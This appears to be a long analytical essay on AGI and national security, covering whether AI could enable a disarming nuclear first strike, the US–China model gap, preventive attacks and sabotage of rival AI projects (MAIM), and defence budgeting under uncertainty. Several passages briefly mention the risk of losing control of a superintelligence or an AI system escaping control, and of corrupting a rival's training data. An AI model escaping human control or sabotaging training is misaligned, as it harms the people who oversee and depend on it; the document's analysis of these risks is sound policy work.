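Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 targets and has the same, independent chance of destroying each. If that chance is 99%, the attacker has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of destroying them all. If it is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-ten risk that at least one target survives to retaliate.

According to the formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, if the fixed cost of attacking is negligible, a first strike with a 37% chance of success is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. Retaliation could destroy several large cities, and it is hard to think of a prize worth more than that loss.

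Weaknesses shared by the defender's weapons would help the attacker. Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of disabling each of 100 launchers. If the launchers fail independently, the chance of disabling all of them is 37%. If they all depend on the same faulty software, so that the attack disables either all of them or none, that chance rises to 99%, although on average one launcher survives in both cases. The defender can guard against this by using several kinds of weapon with as little in common as possible. The attacker can have a similar weakness if it relies on one AI system to find all the targets, because a single successful deception could then spoil the entire attack.

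Targets that the attacker does not know about would help the defender. The last column below assumes that the attacker is only 80% sure it has found every target, and that any target it has missed will survive.

| Chance of destroying each known target | Chance that none of the 100 survives | Same, if the attacker is 80% sure its list is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 29% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 72% |
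| 99.99% | 99% | 79% |

This attacker cannot get above 80%, however accurate its weapons become. After a certain point, better intelligence helps it more than better missiles, and a few well-hidden weapons help the defender more than many known ones.

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops 90% of them, the risk of retaliation from each target falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of escaping all retaliation rises from 37% to 90%. A first strike and a missile defence that would each fail alone might therefore succeed together. Missile defence works much less well against submarines, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, and the same defence would let about 20 of them through.

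AI could threaten a small nuclear arsenal long before it threatened a large and varied one. Britain's nuclear weapons, for example, are all on submarines, and it normally keeps just one submarine at sea, so an attacker would need to find far fewer targets than in an attack on Russia.

### What greater intelligence could not do

Some people answer every practical difficulty by supposing that a superintelligence would find a way round it. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is possible, and there is nothing useful to say about policy. He suggests asking instead what even a superintelligence could not do.

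The laws of physics are one limit on AGI. Fearon's example is that AGI will not invent faster-than-light travel, but the speed of sound in water matters more for hunting submarines. Sound takes about 17 minutes to travel 1,500 km through the sea, and AGI could not make it arrive sooner. In that time, a submarine moving at 5 knots travels about 2.5 km.

Randomness also limits what an AI could predict. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, an AI cannot predict the result because it lacks the detailed measurements it would need. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route the same way, but this protects the choice only until the submarine starts to move. After that, a good enough sensor could follow it.

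Fearon's third limit, the combination of complexity and missing information, is the most important for a first strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would all have to work as planned, and nobody could hold a realistic rehearsal. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on assumptions about the enemy that nobody had been able to check. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Lalwani asks us to imagine somebody telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. A president who ordered a strike on that basis would risk losing American cities if the system was wrong.

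I think the argument about testing is strong but covers only part of the attack. A navy could test its tracking in peacetime, for example by predicting when and where each enemy submarine would return to port. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Several years of correct predictions would be real evidence that a new system worked. But they would not reveal decoys that the enemy was saving for a war, or show that the navy could destroy every submarine at once.

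Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, makes a stronger claim about missing information. In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), he argues that computers cannot be relied on to lift the "fog of war", however powerful they become. In a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies lie. An AI system therefore needs a theory of which reports to ignore, but it cannot safely get that theory from the reports themselves.

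The second reason is that extra data can make the calculation much harder. Suppose two sensors each detect ten vehicles, and a computer has to work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair the detections, and adding a third sensor raises the number of possible matches to about 13 trillion. Computers can quickly find the best match between two sensors, but for three or more the general problem is NP-hard, a difficulty that Geist and his RAND colleagues also raised in their study of hiding and finding.

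The objection to that study applies here too, because real battlefields may rarely produce the hardest cases. Lin adds that an approximate answer may take far less computing than a perfect one. That helps an army hunting tanks more than a state planning a disarming strike, since even finding 98 of 100 nuclear launchers could end in catastrophe.

Geist and Alvin Moon's 2025 RAND paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, takes up the general question by looking for limits in computational complexity and the laws of physics. Such a limit applies to every computer, so it would still hold for better AI models. But it is difficult to show that a real search for submarines or launchers is subject to one. Winter-Levy agrees that the search is extremely hard, but is not sure about calling it computationally intractable, as Geist does.

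### The case that AI could still succeed

In the Situational Awareness chapter on military power, Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He describes sensors, tiny drones and interceptors, and thinks superintelligence might also discover something completely new, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. He admits that we do not know the limits of science or how much practical friction would slow things down.

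Fearon's objections apply to every method Aschenbrenner describes in any detail. The drones, for instance, would have to reach every hidden launcher without the enemy finding any of the drones, since one discovered beside a nuclear missile might start the war. Neither Fearon nor anyone else could give a specific answer to an unknown discovery, but we can infer very little about how likely such a discovery is from the fact that it is possible.

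A better reason to worry, from Pruet and colleagues, is that nuclear forces take decades to replace. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 it would have made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, each meant to serve for about 42 years. Before the last one first went on patrol, sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired.

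Pruet and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Even with a better sensor design, a navy would still have to build thousands of sensors and put them in the ocean, and the same AI could help the submarines. A navy cannot easily make an old hull much quieter, but it can change patrol routes, add decoys and protect the waters its submarines use. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about transparent oceans could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

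*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers whether a country could change its nuclear forces fast enough to keep up with an opponent whose AI kept finding new weaknesses. Such changes usually take so long that it might be unable to. But constant innovation could probably preserve its ability to retaliate, at the risk of a dangerous arms race. This argument suggests that how quickly a country can modify its forces may matter more than how well they are protected on any given day.

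The strongest recent case for the attacker is Pimpale's (2026) *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which argues that countries have failed to achieve a disarming strike mainly because it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can add more for less than its rival spends to stop them. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the advantage would switch to the side with the interceptors. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, which would help a state afford radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

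Pimpale's own evidence suggests a smaller saving. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes mostly on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million, several times as much as the missile. For a larger saving, AI would also have to make parts, testing and assembly far cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this, because a device that helps a satellite determine its orientation can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

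A rich country might also be willing to spend more on threatening a much poorer country's arsenal than that country spends on protecting it. But the poorer country would not have to build expensive new silos in response. Netting and dummy trucks might remain cheaper than the AI designed to see through them, so the balance of costs could differ between parts of the arsenal.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive if AI develops gradually, because threatened states would have time for countermeasures. They are less sure about a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. If one state turned AI progress into weapons faster than its rivals could adapt, those rivals could be vulnerable for a time. Even then, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the difficulty of testing, the slowness of government and the fear of being wrong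 would hold leaders back.

I think AGI could make many nuclear weapons easier to find without making a large, varied and well-run arsenal safe to attack. Only a few of the defender's weapons need to survive, and the defender knows much more about its own forces than the attacker does. That advantage would be much smaller for a country with few weapons, a single kind of launcher or a government that is slow to react.

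### Weakening deterrence without defeating it

An attacker that could destroy 90% of an enemy's nuclear weapons would not have defeated deterrence in Fearon's sense. Most academic theorists would say this ability hardly matters, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think a country that could limit the damage could threaten more believably. AI could therefore change how much risk leaders were willing to take in a crisis, even if it never gave them a safe first strike.

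Rivals would probably respond by building more weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and expect around 1,500 by 2035. A strike that destroyed 90% of the current arsenal would leave 60 warheads. The attacker would have to destroy 96% of 1,500 warheads to leave the same number. China's buildup would offset a large improvement in the attacker's ability, but both countries would spend heavily and have more reason to distrust each other.

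Some responses would also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy's examples are driving missile trucks faster and letting lower-ranking officers decide to launch, in case an attack cuts off their leaders. Pimpale expects more countries to rely on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This policy protects missiles from a first strike but leaves very little time to discover that a warning is false.

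Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear powers seem less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are sure they could retaliate. A government that fears its arsenal could be destroyed has more reason to let machines speed up its decisions, so one country's progress in finding a rival's submarines could lead the rival to automate more of its nuclear forces. According to *Against racing to AGI*, even the impression that a rival could find a country's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence.

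Governments may also be tempted to automate nuclear launches to make their threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked members of the British parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. People found the threat more believable, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. A country could therefore use AI to make its nuclear threats more frightening without gaining any ability to disarm its enemy.

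### Wider access to mass-casualty weapons

Fearon expects the larger danger to come from individuals and small groups. AGI might help them make biological or chemical weapons, and perhaps radiological or even nuclear ones. Threatening retaliation works poorly against people who have no cities to lose and may be impossible to identify. Fearon thinks it obvious that if anyone could make a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

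This danger is also uncertain. Non-state groups have found it hard to produce and spread biological or chemical agents on a large scale, and experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. But Fearon mentions the possibility that AGI could make it easy to create an agent that spreads by itself, which would remove much of the need for factories and delivery systems.

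The United States and China could both be victims, so Fearon sees some chance that they would cooperate, as Washington and Moscow did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Controls would be harder to design this time because the same biological research could produce valuable medicines and vaccines.

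## How long a lead would last and whether rivals would recognise it

Even if AI never made it safe to attack a nuclear power's arsenal, a state with much better AI might still win a cyber campaign or a quick war over territory, but it would have to act before its rivals caught up. Among the leading American companies, a lead often lasts only weeks. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. About a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. OpenAI cannot have copied Fable 5.2 in a week, so the tie mostly shows that the two companies had been making similar progress.

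Whether Fable 5.2 or Astra is ahead depends partly on how much the user spends. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index at its most expensive setting, but 62 at a cheaper one, level with its rivals. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. If those costs reflect computing power, an armed force could run about 20 copies of Astra for every copy of Fable 5.2, which might matter more than a few points on an index.

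### The gap between the United States and China

From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American models by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models from any country have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

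Estimates made in the same year can disagree about whether a lead is growing or shrinking. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged China's DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and the gap to be widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap for leading open-weight models had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

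In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten the best American models at one kind of coding. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November Kimi K3's successor scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Fable 5.2, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months. A recent change in the index's tests accounts for some of the fall.

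Percentages can make the gap between American and Chinese models look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% after DeepSeek's September release, based on one benchmark where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). On the Artificial Analysis index in November, the best Chinese model was 28% below the best American one. When both models do fairly well on a test, there is little room for it to show how much better one of them is.

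A gap measured in months can also be misleading when the pace of progress changes. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and added that each month now brings more progress than before. On Epoch's index, a six-month lead equalled 3 points before September 2024 and has equalled about 7 since. At the pace of summer and autumn 2026, it would equal nearly 14.

The gap can be larger in skills that matter in war. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks such as writing attack code. The strongest cyber models may also be unavailable to rivals. OpenAI lets only approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing.

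Some American models are available only inside the company that made them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better models in-house than their Chinese rivals do, but often take months to release them. If American companies wait three months before releasing a model, Chinese companies wait one, and the public gap is six months, the real gap is eight months.

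### How followers catch up

The easiest way for rivals to catch up is to learn from what the leader has shown to be possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published its method, so everyone else could use it. Employees also take know-how with them when they change companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for first place.

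A company can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's model a huge number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies said that Chinese developers were doing this aggressively to American models, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Distillation works only while the rival's model is available, and it may not copy every skill equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the American models refused to write attack code, because their answers would then include few examples of hacking to learn from.

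A rival could close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design that Soviet spies had obtained. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, cites RAND experts who found that AI companies were years away from reliable protection against the most capable state hackers. But a thief gets only the model that exists on the day of the theft, and needs enough computing power to run and improve it. If the leader keeps advancing and prevents further thefts, the gap opens again.

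Some recent changes could widen the gap. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and one of those companies, Zhipu, has reportedly delayed new models as a result. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation. If AI research increasingly depends on AI, a shortage of chips could limit both China's experiments and the number of automated researchers it can run.

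Money alone has not given the United States a long lead. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, although private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The investment comparison leaves out government money, and the 2.7% gap is another misleading percentage, but one might have expected a 23-fold difference in spending to produce a more obvious lead.

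### When a lead of months matters

Armed forces often take years to adopt a technology, but this delay does not by itself erase a lead in AI. If two armed forces each need four years to turn a new model into a better way of fighting, the one that gets the model seven months earlier will also be ready seven months earlier. But if its rival needs only three years, the rival will be ready first, by five months. Armed forces have often differed by years in how long they take to adopt new technology, so a lead of a few months is easily lost.

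A lead of months matters more when adoption is quick. If a cyber operation takes two months to prepare, a state that is seven months ahead could carry out three in a row before its rival had an equally good model. An AI company can use a new model in its own research even sooner, possibly on the day training finishes.

In the same collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them. Chinese leaders who believed in this plan would have no reason to attack American AI projects, because the plan would depend on those projects.

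### Knowing when somebody has crossed a threshold

All these estimates concern models that outsiders can test. A government would find it much harder to judge a model that its rival kept secret, and it might misjudge its own. Pruet and colleagues note that a model's abilities depend partly on how much computing power it gets for reasoning. A state might therefore own an AI system that could break an enemy's codes and not know it, because nobody had yet given it enough computing power to succeed.

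Pruet and colleagues also worry that AI could make important discoveries inside a small data centre, where an adversary would have almost no way of noticing. They mention public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered it in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but its lead lasted only a few years before academics found it independently and published it. GCHQ did not admit that it had been first until 1997.

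Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote a chapter in the same collection, thinks this kind of uncertainty is the main danger. Governments can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and computer clusters. Kreps fears a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1962, during crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore suggests that reaching AGI sooner could be safer if governments could follow each other's progress. AGI might then help prevent wars by showing leaders how a rival was likely to react to a blockade or new sanctions.

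Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. When he wrote, outside testing of AI models typically lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes tested a model for many months before releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects governments to face the same pressure. He warns that automated systems on both sides could escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening, a "flash war" named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The Cold War rivals had many years to develop stable deterrence and ways of talking to each other, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

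Much of this disagreement comes from their different forecasts. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Kreps is right about the date, faster progress might shorten a dangerous period of uncertainty by many years. If Brundage is right, that period is nearly over, and faster progress would shorten it by only a few months while leaving governments less time to prepare.

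Faster progress can also increase uncertainty. Suppose a government's intelligence about its rival is always six months old. If the rival's AI gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the government's estimate is about 7 points too low. If the pace doubles, so does the error. Kreps's proposal therefore depends much more on openness than on speed. She accepts that openness would be hard to achieve, because a state that revealed its progress might lose out to one that did not.

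### When an attack would pay

A preventive attack, meant to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, could be a missile strike on a data centre, a cyberattack, sabotage or the assassination of researchers.

Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that its rival's AI project will leave it far behind, which would cost it 100, in whatever units its leaders use to compare disasters. An attack costs 40, including the likely retaliation, and has a 50% chance of stopping the project. If the state waits, its expected loss is 100p. If it attacks, it pays the 40 for certain and still faces half the danger, so its expected loss is 40 + 50p. Attacking is better only if

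100p > 40 + 50p

which means that p has to be above 0.8. If falling behind would cost only 20, attacking never pays, because the attack would cost twice as much as the thing it was meant to prevent.

More generally, an attack pays when p is greater than the cost of the attack divided by the product of its chance of success and the cost of falling behind. Cheap sabotage can therefore be tempting when open war is not:

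| Type of attack | Cost | Chance of success | Pays if falling behind costs 100 | Pays if falling behind costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike | 40 | 50% | When p is above 80% | Never |
| Unreliable sabotage | 5 | 20% | When p is above 25% | Never |
| Effective sabotage | 5 | 50% | When p is above 10% | When p is above 50% |

Mueller similarly expects major wars to be the easiest to deter, because the losses they would bring are obvious, and smaller or secret attacks to be harder. A state that carries out sabotage may believe that nobody can prove it was responsible. But if it is wrong, the victim might retaliate, and an attack that took few resources could bring the attacker very heavy losses.

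Leaders act on the value of p they believe. Suppose the true probability is 10%, but frightened advisers persuade a president that it is 90%. The president calculates an expected loss of 90 from waiting and 85 from an open strike, and so orders the strike. At the true probability, the expected loss is 10 from waiting and 45 from striking. Belief in an AI weapon could therefore start a war even if the weapon were impossible. For this reason, Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do, although he recognises that AI companies have good reasons to do so when seeking investors.

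Pruet and colleagues compare a weaker state's choice between attacking and waiting under gradual and abrupt progress. If AI brings its benefits gradually, the state loses more by attacking than by waiting, as in the example where falling behind means a loss of 20. If AI could suddenly give its rival a decisive advantage, the loss from waiting might be closer to 100. Gradual progress also gives the weaker state time to gather information and respond in other ways, and just believing it has this time makes it less likely to attack.

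Gradual progress still carries some risk for the weaker state. Five steps that each set it back by 20 would set it back by 100 in total. If it considered each step separately, it would never attack, and it could end up as badly off as if its rival had advanced all at once. If its leaders foresaw the whole sequence, they might decide to attack at the first step, when the rival had done little to provoke them.

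### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could prevent a race for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state considering a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and so would have little reason to try. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation, whether or not those powers have recognised it.

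The responses Hendrycks and colleagues describe begin with espionage. If a project looked dangerous, a rival could secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. It could then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the data centre, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They think such attacks would be much easier to carry out than to stop. A large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost up to several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

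"Superintelligence Strategy" says that deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would need maintenance. Governments would have to make clear which actions would bring which response, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The paper also recommends that they build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules.

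If progress were gradual, rivals would find it hard to decide when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI merely helps. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, the shift to full autonomy could happen a little at a time. For example, the share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided doubled to 46% between March and October 2026. A rival that attacked at 46% would be starting a conflict over an increase in something OpenAI was already doing in the spring, but if it waited for 100%, it might be too late.

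Governments could still choose a precise line. Mueller notes that explicit red lines make a threat more believable but also show an opponent how far it can safely go. If the line were 50% of research tasks, for example, a company could stop at 49% or count the tasks differently, and an outsider would struggle to check.

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable, so a company might not realise that somebody had sabotaged one. This makes sabotage safer for the attacker but less useful as a deterrent, because a company that blamed a failed run on bad luck would try again.

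Retaliation could be a weak deterrent too. If two countries wrecked each other's AI industries, the one that was behind would lose less, and Mueller thinks it might welcome the exchange. He also points out that American AI is spread across many private companies and is already difficult to attack effectively. MAIM therefore seems best suited to a single giant government project that everyone can see. It would be much harder to apply to a dozen companies improving their products, and if progress were gradual, rivals would seldom gain from attacking them. The worst case would be progress that looked gradual from outside and then suddenly accelerated, because rivals would have no clear line to enforce and little time to act.

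### How racing could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman warn against a race to superintelligence by starting from the beliefs of people who favour racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, they will see a rival's project as a threat to their survival and may go to war to stop it.

Good security would not solve this problem. If China could steal American research, it would keep up and the United States would gain nothing from the race. If it could not, it might decide it had to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might still avoid an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but they think this is unlikely because a project that size would need so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or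 China might believe it could win, which would mean a race so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

The present American lead of less than a year is probably closest to the third case. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up have less reason to attack than leaders who think they are falling permanently behind. Export controls that lengthen the lead by slowing Chinese progress could therefore make a preventive attack more tempting.

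Winning could also be dangerous. A leap sudden enough to overwhelm every other army would leave very little time to learn how to control the AI that made it possible. The few people who did control such a system could use it to seize power in their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than one in nine.

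This result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone, which reflects their belief that even the winner would gain little. If racing alone were worth 8, a state would need to see more than a one-in-three chance of its rival holding back to hold back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be easy to control might well choose a value that high.

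Katzke and Futerman also show why a government might race despite fearing the result. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. It will then build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, but only if the United States could check that China was keeping to it.

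They expect such checks to be possible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that civilian and military AI are almost impossible to tell apart, and that inspections thorough enough to separate them would reveal military and industrial secrets. AI research is similarly hard to separate from commercial work today. OpenAI sells coding agents to customers and uses them to develop its next models, so an inspector would have trouble deciding which of its computers were part of a race.

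## How defence planners can prepare for both possibilities

Defence ministries have to set budgets before anyone settles these arguments. A warship ordered today may still be at sea in the 2060s, but nobody knows whether a rival will have AGI in three years, or how much difference that would make in a war. Planners can bet on a sudden change, bet on a gradual one, or split their spending between the two.

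### What each forecast would do to a budget

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, divides the people who work on AI and national security into three camps. "Sprinters" expect AGI soon and think the country that gets it first will probably stay ahead for good. "Marathoners" expect AI to spread from one industry to the next, perhaps without ever becoming AGI. "Skeptics" think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and see similarities to the dot-com bubble. Each camp would spend money differently:

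| | Sprinters | Marathoners | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Delay or cancel future fighters and submarines to pay for AI | Weigh AI against other programmes case by case | Buy more ships and long-range missiles |
| Data centres | Huge sites for training models | Smaller sites close to users | Only where the benefit is clear |
| Electricity | Any source, as fast as possible | Solar, batteries and gas now, advanced reactors later | Avoid building too much |
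| Allies | Strict embargoes on chips | Long-term partnerships with traditional allies and India | Doubts about chip controls |

Webster says a sprint might delay or cancel programmes such as the Air Force's next fighter, now called the F-47, and the Navy's next attack submarine. The Navy does not plan to buy the first of these submarines until about 2040, so cancelling the submarine programme would free little money before then. Of the two, only the fighter's budget would help much in a race that ended by 2030.

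Even that might not produce much of a lead. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the biggest American cloud companies were spending several hundred billion dollars on AI computing in 2025, while the Pentagon spent about $140 billion on research, development and testing of all kinds. A government that wanted to speed up the race could probably do more by providing what companies cannot easily buy, such as protection from foreign spies and quick permission to build power stations.

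Webster's sprinters hold the threshold view and the marathoners hold something close to the gradual view, but no camp matches the mission-by-mission view. Someone who held that view would want reserve funds that could move quickly to whichever mission changed next. Webster counts Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as skeptics, though they sound more like marathoners in their 2026 writing.

The camps also combine a forecast with a policy, but people who expect AI to become enormously powerful can see that as a reason either to hurry or to slow down. Webster's leading sprinters were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Musk backed calls for a slowdown, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

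Webster recommended the marathoner approach "for now", with the flexibility to change, partly because AGI seemed unlikely in the near term. That forecast looks less reliable now that the best models have moved ahead of Epoch's trend and AI agents do a growing share of the leading companies' research. But faster progress towards AGI doesn't necessarily mean the sprinters are right about war.

### A decision table

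The values in this table are invented. Each is a score from 0 to 100 for how well a plan would serve a country's security if AGI did or did not bring a military threshold.

| Plan | Threshold | No threshold | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for AGI | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| Put adoption first | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| Hedge | 65 | 65 | 25 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best plan's score in the same world. If there is a threshold, for example, a country that put adoption first gets 20 instead of 90, so its regret is 70. The hedge is never the best plan in hindsight, but its largest regret is smaller than any other plan's.

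A planner who is willing to estimate p, the chance of a threshold, can compare expected values instead. The expected value is 30 + 60p for racing, 80 − 60p for putting adoption first, and 65 for the hedge whatever p is. The hedge is best when p is between 25% and about 58%. Putting adoption first is best below that range, and racing is best above it.

For a threshold to occur, somebody has to build AGI within the planning period, and AGI then has to cause a sudden and decisive military change. Suppose a planner thinks AGI, once built, has a 30% chance of causing such a change. If recent progress raises the planner's estimate that AGI will be built in time from 20% to 60%, the chance of a threshold rises only from 6% to 18%, and adoption still ranks first. Even if AGI were certain, the chance of a threshold would be 30%, and the hedge would win narrowly, by 65 to 62. Evidence about submarines,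 countermeasures or how slowly armies adopt AI can therefore matter as much to the budget as evidence about AI models.

The table also leaves out what a rival would do. Suppose racing carries a one-in-four chance of provoking a preventive attack that cuts its value in the threshold world from 90 to 10. Racing is then worth 70 on average in that world, and it beats the hedge only if p is above 87.5%. Jim Mitre similarly argues in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense to someone who cares only about the American lead, but might drive China to race too. A moratorium reduces the danger of an AI system escaping control, but may let another country get ahead. He advises against a strategy that solves one of these problems by making the others worse.

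### Whether a hedge is available

The case for the hedge depends heavily on its score of 65. If a country split its effort in half, and half the effort brought half the benefit, the hedge would score 55 in both worlds, the average of the two pure plans. It would then tie with racing and adoption when p is about 42%, and at any other p one of them would be better.

With a score of 55, the hedge would still be the best choice under the regret rule, because its worst regret is 35, against 50 for racing. It keeps the smallest worst regret until its score falls to 40. A planner who looks only at regret could therefore choose a rather poor compromise, and should first ask what accounts for the extra 10 points.

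Those points have to come from spending that helps whether the change is sudden or gradual. Computing is the best candidate. Webster expected sprinters to need data centres for training models, and marathoners to need them for inference (running existing models). That division has become less clear, because reasoning models use much more computing power when they answer, and automated researchers would also rely on inference. A secure data centre that runs logistics software for the army in an ordinary year could run AI researchers or codebreaking in a crisis. The Pentagon has asked for $29.5 billion for secure data centres and AI supercomputers of this kind, which it calls the AI Arsenal (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*).

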